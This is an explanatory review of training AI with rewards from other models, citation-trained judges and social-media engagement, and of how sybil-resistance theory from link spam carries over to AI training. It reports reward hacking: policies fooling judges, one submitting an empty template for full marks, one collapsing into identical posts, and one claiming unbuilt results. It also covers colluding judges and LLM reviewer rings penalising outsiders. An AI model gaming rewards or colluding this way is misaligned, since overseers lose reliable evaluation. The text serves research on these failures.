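*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewards a model according to another model's written judgments of its output. On tasks with known answers, this worked about as well as training on correct labels. With longer training, however, the model learned to fool the evaluator. Stopping early or mixing in a few correct labels reduced the problem. The choice of evaluator mattered much less than the choice of model being trained, so a better evaluator may not be enough to prevent this.

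### Estimating a judge's reliability from agreement

A panel of judges may be harder to fool than a single judge if developers know which judges to trust. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) criticizes an earlier ranking method for weighting judges by how often their own answers win. Its framework instead estimates each judge's reliability directly, and the judges don't have to be among the models it ranks.

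Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, estimate reliability from agreement on questions that have a right answer. Their method repeats two steps until the numbers settle:

1. Using the current reliabilities, estimate how likely each proposed answer is to be correct.
2. Set each model's reliability to the average probability of the answers it gave.

A model with reliability π then gets a voting weight of ln(πm/(1 − π)), where m is one less than the number of different answers proposed. With four answers, a model that is right 75% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 40% of the time has 0.69. The better model can therefore outvote three of the weaker ones. A model that is right 25% of the time, no better than chance, has a weight of zero.

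Rozza and colleagues tested nine small models on 1,560 questions, estimating the weights on one half and measuring accuracy on the other:

| How the models are weighted | Accuracy, one answer per model | Accuracy, eight samples per model |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 63.0% | 71.4% |
| By agreement | 72.3% | 76.9% |
| By accuracy on labeled questions | 73.0% | 76.2% |

The best single model scored 75.0%. Weighting by agreement helped most on questions where at least one model gave the right answer but that answer didn't win the vote outright. Accuracy on those questions rose from 6.2% with majority voting to 55.5% with agreement weights and eight samples.

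Rozza and colleagues found that the models agreed on wrong answers more often than this method predicts. The method assumes that, once the right answer is fixed, the models make their mistakes independently. An extended version that allowed for shared mistakes was slightly less accurate. The original version gave its chosen answers an average probability of 99.1%, but only 76.9% were right. Counting related answers as separate evidence would produce this kind of overconfidence.

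Rozza and colleagues used the weights to combine answers, not to train models. If the weights were used as a training reward, a policy could raise its estimated reliability by agreeing with the other models more often, whether or not they were right.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Adding judges helps only to the extent that their errors differ. If n judges are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ, averaging their scores is as accurate as averaging the scores of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. With ρ = 0.3, eight judges are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to only 3.3. Judges with correlated errors can therefore act as sybils even if they share no secret word and have no plan to cooperate.

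One likely reason is that developers train their models on much of the same public text, so the models can pick up the same misconceptions. In the extreme case, the pool consists of copies of one model. Jiang and colleagues found that a pool of ten different models did 18.5% better than ten copies of one model, averaged over three benchmarks. Some of that advantage probably came from having more varied replies to learn from, not from better judging.

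Models also tend to prefer their own style. Gao and colleagues had six models rank anonymous answers that included their own, and the models still favored their own. Combining the six rankings reduced the effect considerably, but the gain depended on the method. On a general set of questions, the best single judge had an average correlation of 0.313 with human preferences. Choosing the ranking with the least total disagreement raised this to 0.367, while averaging the ranks gave only 0.300. Three of the six models were versions of GPT-4o, so a preference they shared would have had half the votes.

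Judges may also react to other opinions about a question. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six judges rate the same answers with and without seeing the views of six named fictional people, which were written from the right and wrong options in the benchmarks. The ratings changed, but not in the same direction for every judge, so this influence won't always make judges agree more. The experiment didn't show judges each other's ratings. EigenBench avoids the problem by showing each judge only the two replies it has to compare. A system that takes its rewards from a group discussion may be more exposed to this influence.

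Guerra and colleagues also found that judges often fail to recognize a correct answer. The judges gave high ratings to 73.3% of answers known to be correct, compared with 97.5% when they had the answer key. A judge that can't tell whether an answer is right has to rely on other signs, such as style or confidence, and judges with similar training may well rely on the same ones.

Training can also make the judges more alike. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, all ten models learned from the same winning and losing replies. A measure of how much their replies differed in meaning fell from 0.178 in the first round to 0.142 in the last. The models performed better by the end, but their judgments had probably become less independent.

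## Rewards learned from citations and other human endorsement

A panel of language models can agree because its members share a mistake. Citations add judgments made outside the models by many researchers over many years. They also closely resemble web links, with papers in place of pages.

A new idea has no citations, so developers can't use citation counts to reward a model for proposing it. Instead, they train a judge model to predict from a text how often researchers will cite it, then reward a second model for ideas the judge rates highly.

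### A judge trained on citation counts

For *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) started with 2.1 million papers posted to the preprint server arXiv through 2024. They paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date, and labeled the more cited paper in each pair as preferred. They kept a pair only if the citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them from physics.

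Scientific Judge reads the titles, abstracts and dates of both papers, writes out its reasoning and predicts which paper has more citations. This stage of training uses GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, checked against known citation counts. The tests presented each pair twice, in opposite orders, and counted it as correct only if the judge was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

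| What decides which paper is preferred | Qwen3-4B before and after training | Qwen3-30B before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers through 2024 | 58.1% → 77.3% | 69.7% → 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 64.7% → 80.9% | 71.7% → 83.1% |
| Reviewers' scores at the AI conference ICLR | 65.3% → 79.4% | 76.8% → 88.5% |
| Online attention | 70.5% → 82.6% | 78.1% → 86.3% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 53.1% → 56.3% | 65.0% → 70.6% |

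GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the first test without this training. The judges also improved by 8 to 12 points on pairs with the same author or closely related topics, so author reputation and broad subject don't explain all of the gain.

Citations reflect something that expert readers notice. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), human review scores for 126 papers had a correlation of 0.568 with later citations. Scores from three ways of using language models as reviewers had correlations of 0.238 to 0.380.

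But a judge that reads only titles and abstracts can't check whether a method works. In one of Tong and colleagues' examples, the judge correctly predicted more citations for a paper about an optimization algorithm than for one about synthetic training data, partly on the grounds that optimization was the more lasting topic. Using the topic to predict citations is sensible, but it would work just as well if the algorithm were mediocre.

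### From predicting citations to proposing ideas

Tong and colleagues used this judge to train Scientific Thinker, a model that is given the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and generates a title and abstract for a proposed follow-up. It generates eight proposals for each paper. The judge compares each proposal with the other seven, and a proposal's reward is the share of those comparisons it wins.

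The eight rewards in a group always average 0.5, because each of the 28 comparisons has exactly one winner. This is true whether the proposals are excellent or all use the same trick, so developers can't detect the trick by watching for a rise in the average reward and need some other test.

Tong and colleagues had GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro vote on pairs of proposals. After one pass of training on 4,000 papers, the 30-billion-parameter version beat the untrained version in 81.5% of comparisons. It still won 73.0% when an untrained judge supplied the rewards, so most of the improvement over 50% didn't depend on citation data.

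The three voting models got the same prompt as the judge that gave the rewards, which was to pick the proposal that would have the higher citation count. Their majority vote was correct on 84.4% of pairs of real papers, but those papers had not been optimized to score well with a judge. Tong and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that nobody has carried out the winning proposals.

*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) gives some reason to doubt such votes. It gave two idea generators only literature from before a cutoff date, then compared their ideas with papers from the following 30 months. An idea scored well if it matched a paper that was highly cited or appeared at a good venue. The generator that could look up earlier papers scored 2.5 times as high as the one that couldn't, but a language model judging the ideas found no significant difference. Ideas the judge considered more novel tended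 to score lower when compared with the later papers (a correlation of −0.29). Jiang's judge did not have Tong and colleagues' citation training, so the result casts more doubt on the evaluation than on Scientific Judge itself.

### Comparing ideas for the same goal

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, object that a judge trained on pairs of abstracts may learn to reward popular topics or the way authors phrase their results. They used a language model to split each of about 100,000 computer science papers into a research goal and an idea for reaching it, leaving out the results. They then sorted the papers into five classes by average citations per year. Papers in the lowest class had about a third of a citation a year or less, and those in the highest had 40 or more.

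The reward model, built on Qwen3-8B, picked the right class 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 without further training. A simple classifier that used only word counts from the research goal, not the idea itself, got 34.5%. The choice of problem alone evidently predicts a good deal about citations.

In Kale and colleagues' training, the policy writes four ideas for the same goal. If the reward model gives a bonus for a popular goal, all four ideas get the same bonus, which cancels out, so the policy can't exploit it. Scientific Thinker's prompt, however, allows it to switch to a different problem, so it could raise its reward by choosing a more fashionable one.

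Kale and colleagues used one half of their papers to train the reward model and the other half to train and test the idea generator. For evaluation, three GPT models that had played no part in the reward compared each generated idea with the idea in a real paper that had the same goal. They judged the following shares of 7,472 generated ideas to be impactful:

| Evaluator | Untrained model | After imitating real ideas | After reinforcement learning |
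|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 27.3% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% | 59.5% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.5% | 4.8% | 19.9% |
| Majority of the three | 30.7% | 26.6% | 51.7% |

All three evaluators ranked the reinforcement-learning version first, but their percentages differ too much to be read as the share of ideas that would really have an impact.

Kale and colleagues also report a score that gives an idea more weight if the real paper was highly cited. Their figures don't fit their formula. For GPT-4.1's judgments of the final model, the rejected ideas would need an average weight of about 6.5 to match the reported figures, but the maximum weight is 5.

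### Likes and reposts as a reward

Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, used a faster kind of endorsement, engagement on the social network Bluesky. They scored posts that shared news articles by their reposts, replies and likes, weighted 9, 4 and 1. They then subtracted the average score of the same user's recent posts, so that people with many followers had no advantage.

A program computes the reward for a new post without anyone publishing it. The program measures how similar the post's meaning is to that of every old post, multiplies each similarity by the old post's success on a scale from 0 to 1, and uses the highest product as the reward. An exact copy of the most successful old post would therefore get the full reward of 1, even if the new post was supposed to be about a different article. Krishnan and Evans don't report this happening, but the model, a version of Qwen2.5 with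 half a billion parameters, learned other shortcuts.

For the first 80 steps, the model wrote varied posts. By about step 100, all eight posts in a group were identical and contained little more than the article's title and a link. Krishnan and Evans explain that identical posts avoided the penalties and produced no further updates. The lack of updates explains why the model kept writing these posts, but the penalties better explain why it started, since together they could outweigh the reward for a good post.

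After Krishnan and Evans added a penalty for identical posts, the model began repeating phrases within a post. At another point, it copied out its own instructions. They reduced the penalties, reworded the instructions and added a phase of harder tasks. They report that these changes improved the posts but leave a full evaluation for later.

### Fooling the judge while the data stay fixed

The Bluesky data didn't change while the model learned these shortcuts. The model's posts never appeared on the network, so they gained no likes and influenced no users. The model exploited only the procedure that turned past engagement into rewards.

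A policy could exploit a citation judge in the same way, perhaps by using fashionable terms, making confident claims or choosing a popular topic. No published experiment appears to show this for a judge trained on citations. Tong and colleagues trained Scientific Thinker only briefly and don't report testing longer training.

In a related project, described in *Debate as Reward* (2026), a language model judged research ideas and rewarded those that matched the abstract of a real paper, which it was given. The model generating the ideas learned to submit an empty template with a note saying that the explanation should go there. The judge filled in the missing idea from the abstract, found that it matched, and gave full marks. The average reward stayed near zero for six rounds of training, then rose to nearly 1 by the eleventh. The researchers noticed the problem only when they read some of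 the outputs with full marks, and fixed it by changing the judge.

One of Kale and colleagues' sample outputs may be a milder case. After reinforcement learning, the model proposed a system with several named modules to stop people from fooling face recognition with photos or masks. It claimed that the system, which nobody had built, achieved the best known results on two benchmarks. The training texts were supposed to contain no results. An evaluator could easily mistake such a claim for evidence, although one example can't show whether the reward encouraged it.

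### Changing the data behind the next judge

Web links gave search engines useful information as long as people made them for readers. Once links affected rankings, people also made them to raise a page's ranking. Citations can change in the same way, because universities, funders and employers use them to assess researchers. Researchers therefore had a reason to manipulate citations long before anyone used them to train AI.

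*Citation Farming on ResearchGate* (Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) describes something close to a link farm on that site, where researchers can upload papers without review. Five suspicious accounts had uploaded 2,988 papers, of which about 1,000 seemed to exist only to cite certain authors. The recent papers often looked machine-written and made little sense. The study also found 240 groups of papers with identical reference lists. Such groups supplied 224 of one author's 436 citations and 22 of another's 27.

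These papers work like boosting pages. Their content hardly matters, and apart from a few references added to make the lists look natural, they cite the beneficiaries directly. Language models may have made citation farms easier to build, as cheap domains did for link farms. From 2022 on, the accounts published several new papers a month.

Other schemes involve established journals or the citation databases themselves:

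- Journals can cite each other to raise their rankings, a practice called citation stacking. *Can open citation data detect citation stacking?* (2026) mentions a Brazilian scheme that drew wide attention in 2013.
- *Trust-Aware Citation Cartel Ranking in Scholarly Knowledge Graphs* (2026) identifies a group of 1,079 papers with 8,603 citations among themselves, 254 times the expected number. This makes the group a candidate for investigation but doesn't prove misconduct.
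- *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) describes "sneaked references", which publishers' records contain but the papers themselves don't. No reader can see them, but databases count them.

#### What false citations would do to a judge

Unlike a bought link, which directly raises the target page's ranking, a bought citation affects a citation-trained judge only through the labels on its training pairs. Under Tong and colleagues' rules, if two papers have the same number of citations, up to 18 each, 8 more for one of them can turn the two into a training pair with that paper as the winner. If a paper has 2 citations and its rival has 10, 16 more for the first paper reverse the label.

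A few hundred wrong labels out of 720,341 would have little effect, especially if they favored unrelated papers. To bias the judge, the false citations would have to favor papers that share a feature visible in the title or abstract, such as a topic or writing style. Citation farms have no reason to aim for this because they sell to individual authors, but language models could produce such a pattern unintentionally.

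*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how models choose what to cite. Eleven models wrote short reviews and position pieces, each time choosing up to 10 references from 30 real papers shown with made-up author names and no citation counts. The most popular tenth of the papers received between 23% and 30% of the citations, compared with 15.6% under random choice. The models from three companies mostly favored the same papers. Eight human experts showed no such shared preference, though one of them completed most of the tasks.

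In a second experiment, the researchers added the models' own papers to the pool for the next round. After eleven rounds, only one paper in twelve was real, and the real papers' share of citations had fallen from 100% to 15.6%. That is still nearly twice the share they would get from random choice, so the models didn't favor machine-written papers. Those papers got most of the citations because there were so many of them, just as a link farm can succeed through the number of its pages.

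This was a closed experiment on one research topic. If something similar happened in the real literature, the next citation judge would learn partly from the preferences of earlier models.

Invented references are a smaller threat to citation counts, because citing a paper that doesn't exist doesn't raise a real paper's count. But they show that machine-written citations get past reviewers. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) found no invented references in the 2021 conference papers it checked and 38 in four sets of proceedings from 2025. *GhostCite* (2026) found invalid citations in about 1% of papers at AI and computer security conferences.

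#### Collusion in peer review

Peer review influences which papers people see and cite, and some AI evaluators learn from reviews directly. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one system trained on papers, reviews, decisions and later citations, and another that learned from past reviews which new ideas to keep. AI may also write the reviews. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) cites a report in *Nature* that AI generated 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference.

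At large conferences, reviewers can bid for the papers they want to review. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) collects public posts in which reviewers ask strangers to bid on each other's papers and give high scores. The posts don't show how many deals succeed. In theory, the deals are fragile, because a reviewer who has already been assigned the partner's paper gains nothing further from praising it. Xing and Brian argue that repeated conferences sustain the deals, since authors see the reviews of their own papers and can drop a partner who cheats.

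The rest of the evidence comes from a simulated conference. Two people who agreed to collude raised their chance of acceptance by 3.2 percentage points. Collusion displaced 70 honest papers, but the average quality of accepted papers changed by just 0.002, so a conference that tracked only average quality would miss the damage.

*When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses simulation, placing a ring of 20 people among 10,000 reviewers and giving each paper four reviewers. With random assignment, a ring member's paper has on average 4 × 19/9,999, or 0.0076, allies among its reviewers, and the ring got 0.243% of its papers accepted through collusion. When each ally's bid to review a paper had a 30% chance of success, at least one ally almost always got the paper, and the share accepted through collusion rose to 71.0%. Adding honest reviewers dilutes a ring only if its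 members can't choose whom they review, whereas link spammers could always choose which pages to link to.

In a smaller simulation, Li and colleagues had language models play the reviewers. DeepSeek models in a ring gave unfairly low scores to outsiders' papers in 75% of cases, compared with 12% for reviewers outside the rings. Ring members told to care only about their own papers still gave outsiders unfairly low scores in 39% of cases.

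There is evidence for each step by which manipulated or machine-written papers could affect a future reward, but not for the whole sequence. Wang and colleagues reviewed 230 publications and institutional records and found no case where anyone had traced a particular AI-written paper or review into a training set and then to a change in a model.

### Fixed records and separate evaluators

Developers could reply that old citations can't be changed, and that they can keep the models that evaluate a policy separate from those that train it.

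Nothing Scientific Thinker writes during a training run can add a citation to the data its judge learned from. In majority-vote training, by contrast, the policy produces all the votes itself. But a fixed record doesn't protect the judge, as the Bluesky experiment showed, and it keeps any manipulation that happened before it was copied.

Old papers also keep collecting citations. Kale and colleagues used papers from 2010 to 2024 but counted their citations in March 2026, so the counts include citations from papers that language models helped to write. Developers could leave out citations made after a certain date, but their judge would then be trained on less information about newer research. Scientific Judge was still accurate on papers from the year after its training data ended, but Tong and colleagues didn't test a longer gap.

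Separate evaluators can catch a trick that works on only one judge. *GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to read summaries of two papers and predict the main insight of a later paper that built on both. One Gemini model scored the predictions during training, and a newer one judged the final tests. The newer judge rated the trained model's predictions 34% closer to the real insights than Gemini 3 Pro's. A model from another company also ranked the trained model first, and Scientific Judge preferred its ideas to the untrained model's in 68% of comparisons.

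A trick that works on all the evaluators would pass such a test. In Alemohammad and colleagues' experiment, a single shared pattern explained about 70% of the variation in the models' preferences. The best mixture of models still left 55% of the excess concentration of citations, so adding evaluators from other companies may help less than one would expect from their number.

People can provide a more independent check. He-Yueya and colleagues had two doctoral students rate how close 60 predictions came to the real insights, and their ratings correlated at 0.761 with the newer judge's. Jiang's method relies on what researchers later published and cited, which a policy can't influence if its ideas stay private. But applying the method to new ideas takes years, and a good idea that nobody else pursued gets no credit.

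## Fake identities and the limits of graph-based scoring

Link farms, citation farms and the greenbeard personas all depend on one party controlling several nodes that a score counts separately. No formula that relies on the graph alone can completely remove this weakness. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proved this for a large class of scores that includes ordinary PageRank.

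### The copying argument

A reputation function scores each node in a graph of endorsements. It is symmetric if it depends only on the graph's structure, so that renaming the nodes doesn't change their scores. Ordinary PageRank is symmetric, but a version that sends all random jumps to one chosen page isn't, because it treats that page differently from the others.

Suppose node v scores lower than node w. The owner of v creates a second copy of the whole graph, with the same links between the copies as between the originals. Swapping every original's name with its copy's would leave the doubled graph unchanged, so a symmetric function must give w and its copy equal scores. The owner of v used to rank below w and now controls a copy of w that ties with it, without getting any new links from anyone else.

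In the four-page graph used earlier to explain PageRank, page 1 ranks last and page 3 first. If the owner of page 1 copies the graph, the copy of page 3 ties for first place. The owner's share of the random surfer's visits rises from 8.8% to 54.4%.

The theorem depends on the following conditions:

- The function is symmetric.
- The function is nontrivial, meaning that it doesn't simply rank all nodes equally.
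- An attacker can create nodes and link them freely. The attacker can also divide incoming links from other people among these identities, but can't increase their total.
- The function fails if even one node in one graph can improve its rank this way.

In the lecture slides *Network Economics*, Loiseau (2016) adds that the result holds even if the attacker can create only one extra node. But the last condition is very strict. The theorem doesn't cover how large the gain is, what resources it requires or how often the opportunity arises, so a function can fail the test and still be hard to exploit.

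Functions that start from a chosen node can escape the theorem. Max-flow, for example, treats links as pipes and measures how much trust can flow from the starting node to each other node. Loiseau notes that under max-flow, sybils can't raise their owner's score but can still improve its rank, since a node's rank can also improve when other nodes' scores fall. PathRank, which uses the shortest path from the starting node, prevents both.

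*Trust Is in the Eye of the Beholder* (DeFigueiredo, Barr and Wu, 2008) proves a similar result for systems that give each party a single score for everyone to use. Any such system is exploitable if its scores depend at all on other people's opinions. A personalized system can avoid this. In the paper's example, Alice trusts anyone she can reach through an unbroken chain of strong endorsements. Strangers can create a thousand identities that praise each other, but no chain leads from Alice to them.

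This result seems compatible with Cheng and Friedman's, although DeFigueiredo and colleagues present it as a contradiction. Cheng and Friedman's theorem doesn't cover scores computed from a chosen node's point of view. The later proof also uses a stricter standard. In it, one party decides to trust nobody, and any influence others then have on a score counts as exploitation.

### What protection costs

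Since symmetric scores can't rule out a gain from sybils, it is more useful to know what that gain costs an attacker. *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton and colleagues, 2018) studies this as a game between a spammer and a search engine. The spammer can create nodes and change their links for free, and can pay to take over any existing node that isn't trusted. The search engine chooses the ranking function and can raise a node's price by watching it closely. The prices of all untrusted nodes add up to 1, so watching some more closely means watching others less.

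A ranking has a spam resistance of σ if the search engine can set prices so that every attack costs at least σ times the score it gains. With a resistance of 0.15, a spammer who takes over nodes worth 3% of the total price can get at most 20% of the total score. With zero resistance, the spammer can get some score for free.

Any ranking that ignores which nodes are trusted has no resistance to fake identities, however much spam detection is added. If a graph consists of two identical copies of a network, one copy must receive at least half of the score, and that copy could belong to the spammer.

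Distortion measures how much accuracy a ranking gives up. It compares each node's score with the share of visits the node would get from a surfer who follows links forever and never jumps. The distortion is the largest factor by which any score overstates or understates that share, ignoring scores too small to matter. A perfect match has a distortion of 1.

| Ranking | Where random jumps land | Spam resistance | Distortion |
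|---|---|---|---|
| Only trusted pages get a score | no surfer involved | unlimited | usually very high |
| Ordinary PageRank | every page equally | 0 | can be very high |
| PageRank from one trusted page | that page | at least 1 − c | usually very high |
| Min-PPR, using k trusted pages | a mixture that depends on the graph | at least (1 − c)/3k, under conditions | close to 1, under conditions |

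Sending every jump to one trusted page protects well because the surfer can no longer land on a spammer's new pages by chance, so the spammer has to take over a page the surfer already visits. If that page's score is x, the surfer arrives there at a rate of about x and then stays on the spammer's pages until the next jump, for an average of 1/0.15, or 6.7, steps. The spammer's total score is therefore at most about x/0.15.

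But the trusted page itself then receives at least 15% of all visits. If it would otherwise be an average page among a million, the ranking inflates its score by a factor of at least 150,000.

Min-PPR, short for the minimum of several personalized PageRanks, reduces this distortion. It computes PageRank once for each of k trusted pages, with all jumps going to that page, then takes each page's lowest score and rescales the results to sum to 1. A trusted page gets a large bonus only in its own computation, so taking the minimum removes the bonus, provided that the trusted pages aren't too close together. According to Farach-Colton and colleagues, Google used Min-PPR and never used uniform jumps for web search.

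The minimum of these PageRanks, once rescaled, is also a PageRank with the same damping factor but a different reset distribution. The last three rankings in the table therefore differ only in their reset distributions.

The proofs for Min-PPR require the surfer's location to become nearly independent of the starting page well before the next jump. At the usual damping factor of c = 0.85, jumps are so frequent that no graph with more than one node meets this condition. Suppose that on a web of a billion pages, a surfer who never jumps needs 30 steps to reach this near-independence. For the theorem to guarantee a distortion of at most 2, the surfer can then jump at most once in about 190,000 steps, which means a damping factor above 0.99999.

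Rare jumps also let the surfer stay longer on a spammer's pages. With 20 trusted pages, the guaranteed spam resistance in this example is only about 0.00000009, so the theorem doesn't rule out someone capturing the whole ranking by paying a ten-millionth of the total price. These are worst-case guarantees, so Min-PPR may do much better in practice, but they don't show that it resists spam at the usual settings.

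### Counting only the first visit

PageRank counts every visit by the random surfer, so a page's owner can gain by linking to pages that send the surfer back. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* (Hopcroft and Sheldon, 2008) removes this advantage by counting only whether the surfer arrives. A page's score is the probability that a surfer starting from the reset distribution reaches the page before the next jump. The page's own links can't affect this probability, because the surfer doesn't follow them until after arriving.

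The two scores are closely related:

PageRank = (1 − c) × hitting-time score / probability that a surfer leaving the page jumps before returning

In the link farm with 1,000 boosting pages and no outside links, the surfer has a 1/N chance of starting on the target and an 850/N chance of starting on a boosting page and following its link to the target. The target's hitting-time score is therefore 851/N, whether it links back to the boosting pages or has no outgoing links, but its PageRank depends on which it does. If the target links back, the surfer jumps before returning with probability 0.2775, which gives a PageRank of 460/N. If it has no outgoing links, its PageRank is 128/N.

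The farm still gives its target a large advantage, however. A page with no incoming links has a PageRank of 0.15/N and a hitting-time score of 1/N. The target's advantage over such a page falls from a factor of about 3,070 under PageRank to 851 under hitting time.

Hopcroft and Sheldon prove that sybils help an attacker only by receiving random jumps. If jumps land on the sybils with total probability ρ, an attacker whose original score was r can reach at most (1 − ρ)r + ρ. Under uniform jumps, 1,000 sybils on a web of a billion pages add at most about a millionth to the attacker's score. In a small network where nearly all nodes are sybils, the attacker's score can approach 0.85 while everyone else's approaches zero. If all jumps go to a fixed set of trusted nodes, ρ is zero and sybils add nothing.

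Attackers can still lower other pages' scores by removing links, but a page can lose only the part of its score that came from walks that reached the attacker's page first. By changing links alone, an attacker can't overtake any page with at least twice the attacker's score. At c = 0.85, the attacker can catch up with at most 13 pages whose scores are at least 50% higher.

#### A separate score for each observer

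*Personalized Hitting Time for Informative Trust Mechanisms Despite Sybils* (Liu, Parkes and Seuken, 2016) proposes starting every walk from the person who wants to know whom to trust. A walk therefore never starts at an attacker's sybil, and it can reach one only after passing through the attacker, when it has already counted toward the attacker's score. The attacker's best strategy is to stop endorsing anyone else, and adding sybils doesn't improve it.

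Personalized PageRank also starts from the observer, but return visits still raise a node's score. An attacker can exploit this with only one sybil, by linking it back and forth with their main identity. In simulations with 500 agents who each rated 50 others, this raised an attacker by roughly 70 places under personalized PageRank but hardly changed personalized hitting time.

Liu and colleagues also measured how often honest agents using the scores chose reliable partners. Personalized hitting time did best when attackers with ten sybils each made up more than 4% of agents in sparse networks or 10% in dense ones. With fewer attackers, its protection slightly reduced accuracy. PageRank and the ordinary hitting-time score did slightly better in sparse networks, and a simple average of ratings did best in dense ones.

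The networks were artificial, and the analysis assumes that nobody outside the attack endorses a sybil. That assumption fails for attackers like the greenbeards, whose replies can earn votes from honest judges.

### What happened on social networks

Social networks seemed to offer a natural barrier against fake accounts, or sybils, because getting a real person to accept an account as a friend is harder than creating the account. *SoK*, by Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, surveys the defenses built on this idea. The defenses assume that a network under attack has two regions, one of honest users and one of fake accounts, with only a few links, called attack edges, between them. They also assume that no part of the honest region is isolated from the rest.

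SybilLimit, one of these defenses, decides whether an honest user should accept another account. In a simplified version, the user and the account each use random walks to sample about √m of the network's m friendships. In a network with 800,000 friendships, each sample contains about 900. The user accepts the account if the two samples share a friendship. Samples from two honest users often overlap, for the same reason that two people in a fairly small group often share a birthday. Walks from a fake account mostly stay among other fake accounts, so its sample rarely overlaps with an honest user's.

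Real networks turned out to have a different structure. Alvisi and colleagues cite several studies showing that honest users form close communities with relatively few friendships between them, and their own experiments support this finding. A walk can therefore stay inside one community. A defense that uses sparse connections to detect fake accounts may have trouble distinguishing them from honest users in another community.

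Alvisi and colleagues also calculated what an attacker would need to avoid detection. In their simulated attack, the attacker copies a real network exactly, as in Cheng and Friedman's theorem, and then proposes as many friendships across the two copies as the original network contains. They tracked conductance, which is low when some large group has few connections to the rest:

| Network | Estimated conductance before the attack | 1% of proposals accepted | 10% accepted |
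|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP, co-authors of papers | 0.016 | 0.006 | 0.031 |
| Epinions, a product review site | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.027 |
| Facebook users in New Orleans | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Wikipedia editors | 0.048 | 0.005 | 0.053 |

When honest users accepted 1% of the proposals, a drop in conductance exposed the gap between the real network and the copy, but at 10% there was no detectable drop. Reaching 10% on the Facebook network took 81,434 attack edges, about 1.3 per honest user. Other properties were even easier to imitate. The copy has the same distribution of friend counts as the original without any attack edges, and with a single attack edge, the longest distance between two users at most doubles.

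Attackers on the Chinese social network RenRen succeeded with much less effort. Alvisi and colleagues report that advanced defenses were ineffective against their crude attacks, which lacked the structure the defenses relied on. Random-walk methods became effective again when combined with simple checks on other properties of the graph.

They recommend using personalized PageRank to list the most trustworthy accounts near an honest user, instead of trying to classify every account. This is easier because its assumptions are more likely to hold within one community than across a whole network. It also breaks the symmetry in Cheng and Friedman's theorem, since the list depends on who requests it.

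### From spammers to policies

These results concern people who create pages or accounts, so applying them to AI rewards is an inference. The table compares the three cases using the earlier questions about nodes, edges, cost and anchor.

| | Link spammer | Policy rewarded for agreement among its rollouts | Model in a pool of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes it controls | its own pages, a small part of the web | every rollout | itself |
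| Extra nodes | as many as the spammer can afford | none, because the trainer fixes the number | none, unless its developer enters another version |
| Edges it controls | links from its own pages | all edges, through the text it writes | its own judgments |
| Who pays | the spammer | the trainer | whoever runs the pool |
| What the scorer can see | pages, but often not who owns them | every answer and where it came from | every reply and judgment, with its author |
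| Anchor | trusted pages, if the search engine uses them | none, unless the trainer adds checked answers | none, unless people also judge |

#### Where the sybil theorem applies

Cheng and Friedman's theorem applies directly to citation counts, because authors can add papers that cite their own work. It may also apply to a ranking in which models judge each other, if a company can enter several versions of its model. It doesn't apply to 64 rollouts from one policy, because the attack requires adding at least one node.

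The symmetry argument behind the theorem still works with a fixed number of rollouts. Suppose that in one group, 40 answers agree on the correct result and 24 agree on a wrong one. In a second group with the same pattern of edges, 40 agree on the wrong result and 24 on the correct one. A symmetric score can't distinguish the two groups, so if it favors the correct answers in the first, it must favor the wrong ones in the second.

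This applies to majority voting and eigenvector centrality. CoRE also uses the model's confidence, but the policy produces that too, so a wrong cluster can have the same confidence as a correct one. A different formula can change which patterns score highest, but it can't tie the scores to correctness without outside information.

#### Costs and control are reversed

In Farach-Colton and colleagues' game, creating new nodes is free, but taking over existing ones is expensive. A policy can't add rollouts, because their number is fixed, and it already controls all of them. The idea of spam resistance therefore barely applies to rollouts, since a trainer can't make some of them harder to capture by watching them more closely, and the policy has no budget that could run out.

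#### Where hitting time could help

Hitting time relies on the direction of links, because a page's owner controls the links leaving the page but not those leading to it. Edges in a similarity graph have no direction, so an answer that imitates a popular answer's wording strengthens its connection in both directions. Hopcroft and Sheldon's guarantee no longer holds, even if every walk starts from a trusted answer, because a wrong answer can imitate the trusted one too. Requiring the same final result, as CoRE does, blocks wrong results but not bad reasoning that ends in the right one.

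Judgments between models do have a direction, so the guarantee should hold for them, and a model couldn't raise its own hitting-time score by changing how it judges. But two models could still help each other and hurt the rest. In the earlier calculation with two greenbeards and three honest personas, suppose walks start from a random honest persona and c = 0.85. If the greenbeards stop judging fairly and prefer each other's replies 99% of the time, each greenbeard's score rises from 0.53 to 0.60 and each honest persona's falls from 0.69 to 0.52, which puts the greenbeards ahead.

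The social-network defenses have a different problem with rollouts. SybilLimit starts from a user known to be honest, and rollouts have no equivalent until the trainer supplies a checked answer. This problem remains even though CoRE never joins answers with different results, which separates right and wrong answers completely, a cleaner split than the defenses assume.

#### What the trainer can see and hide

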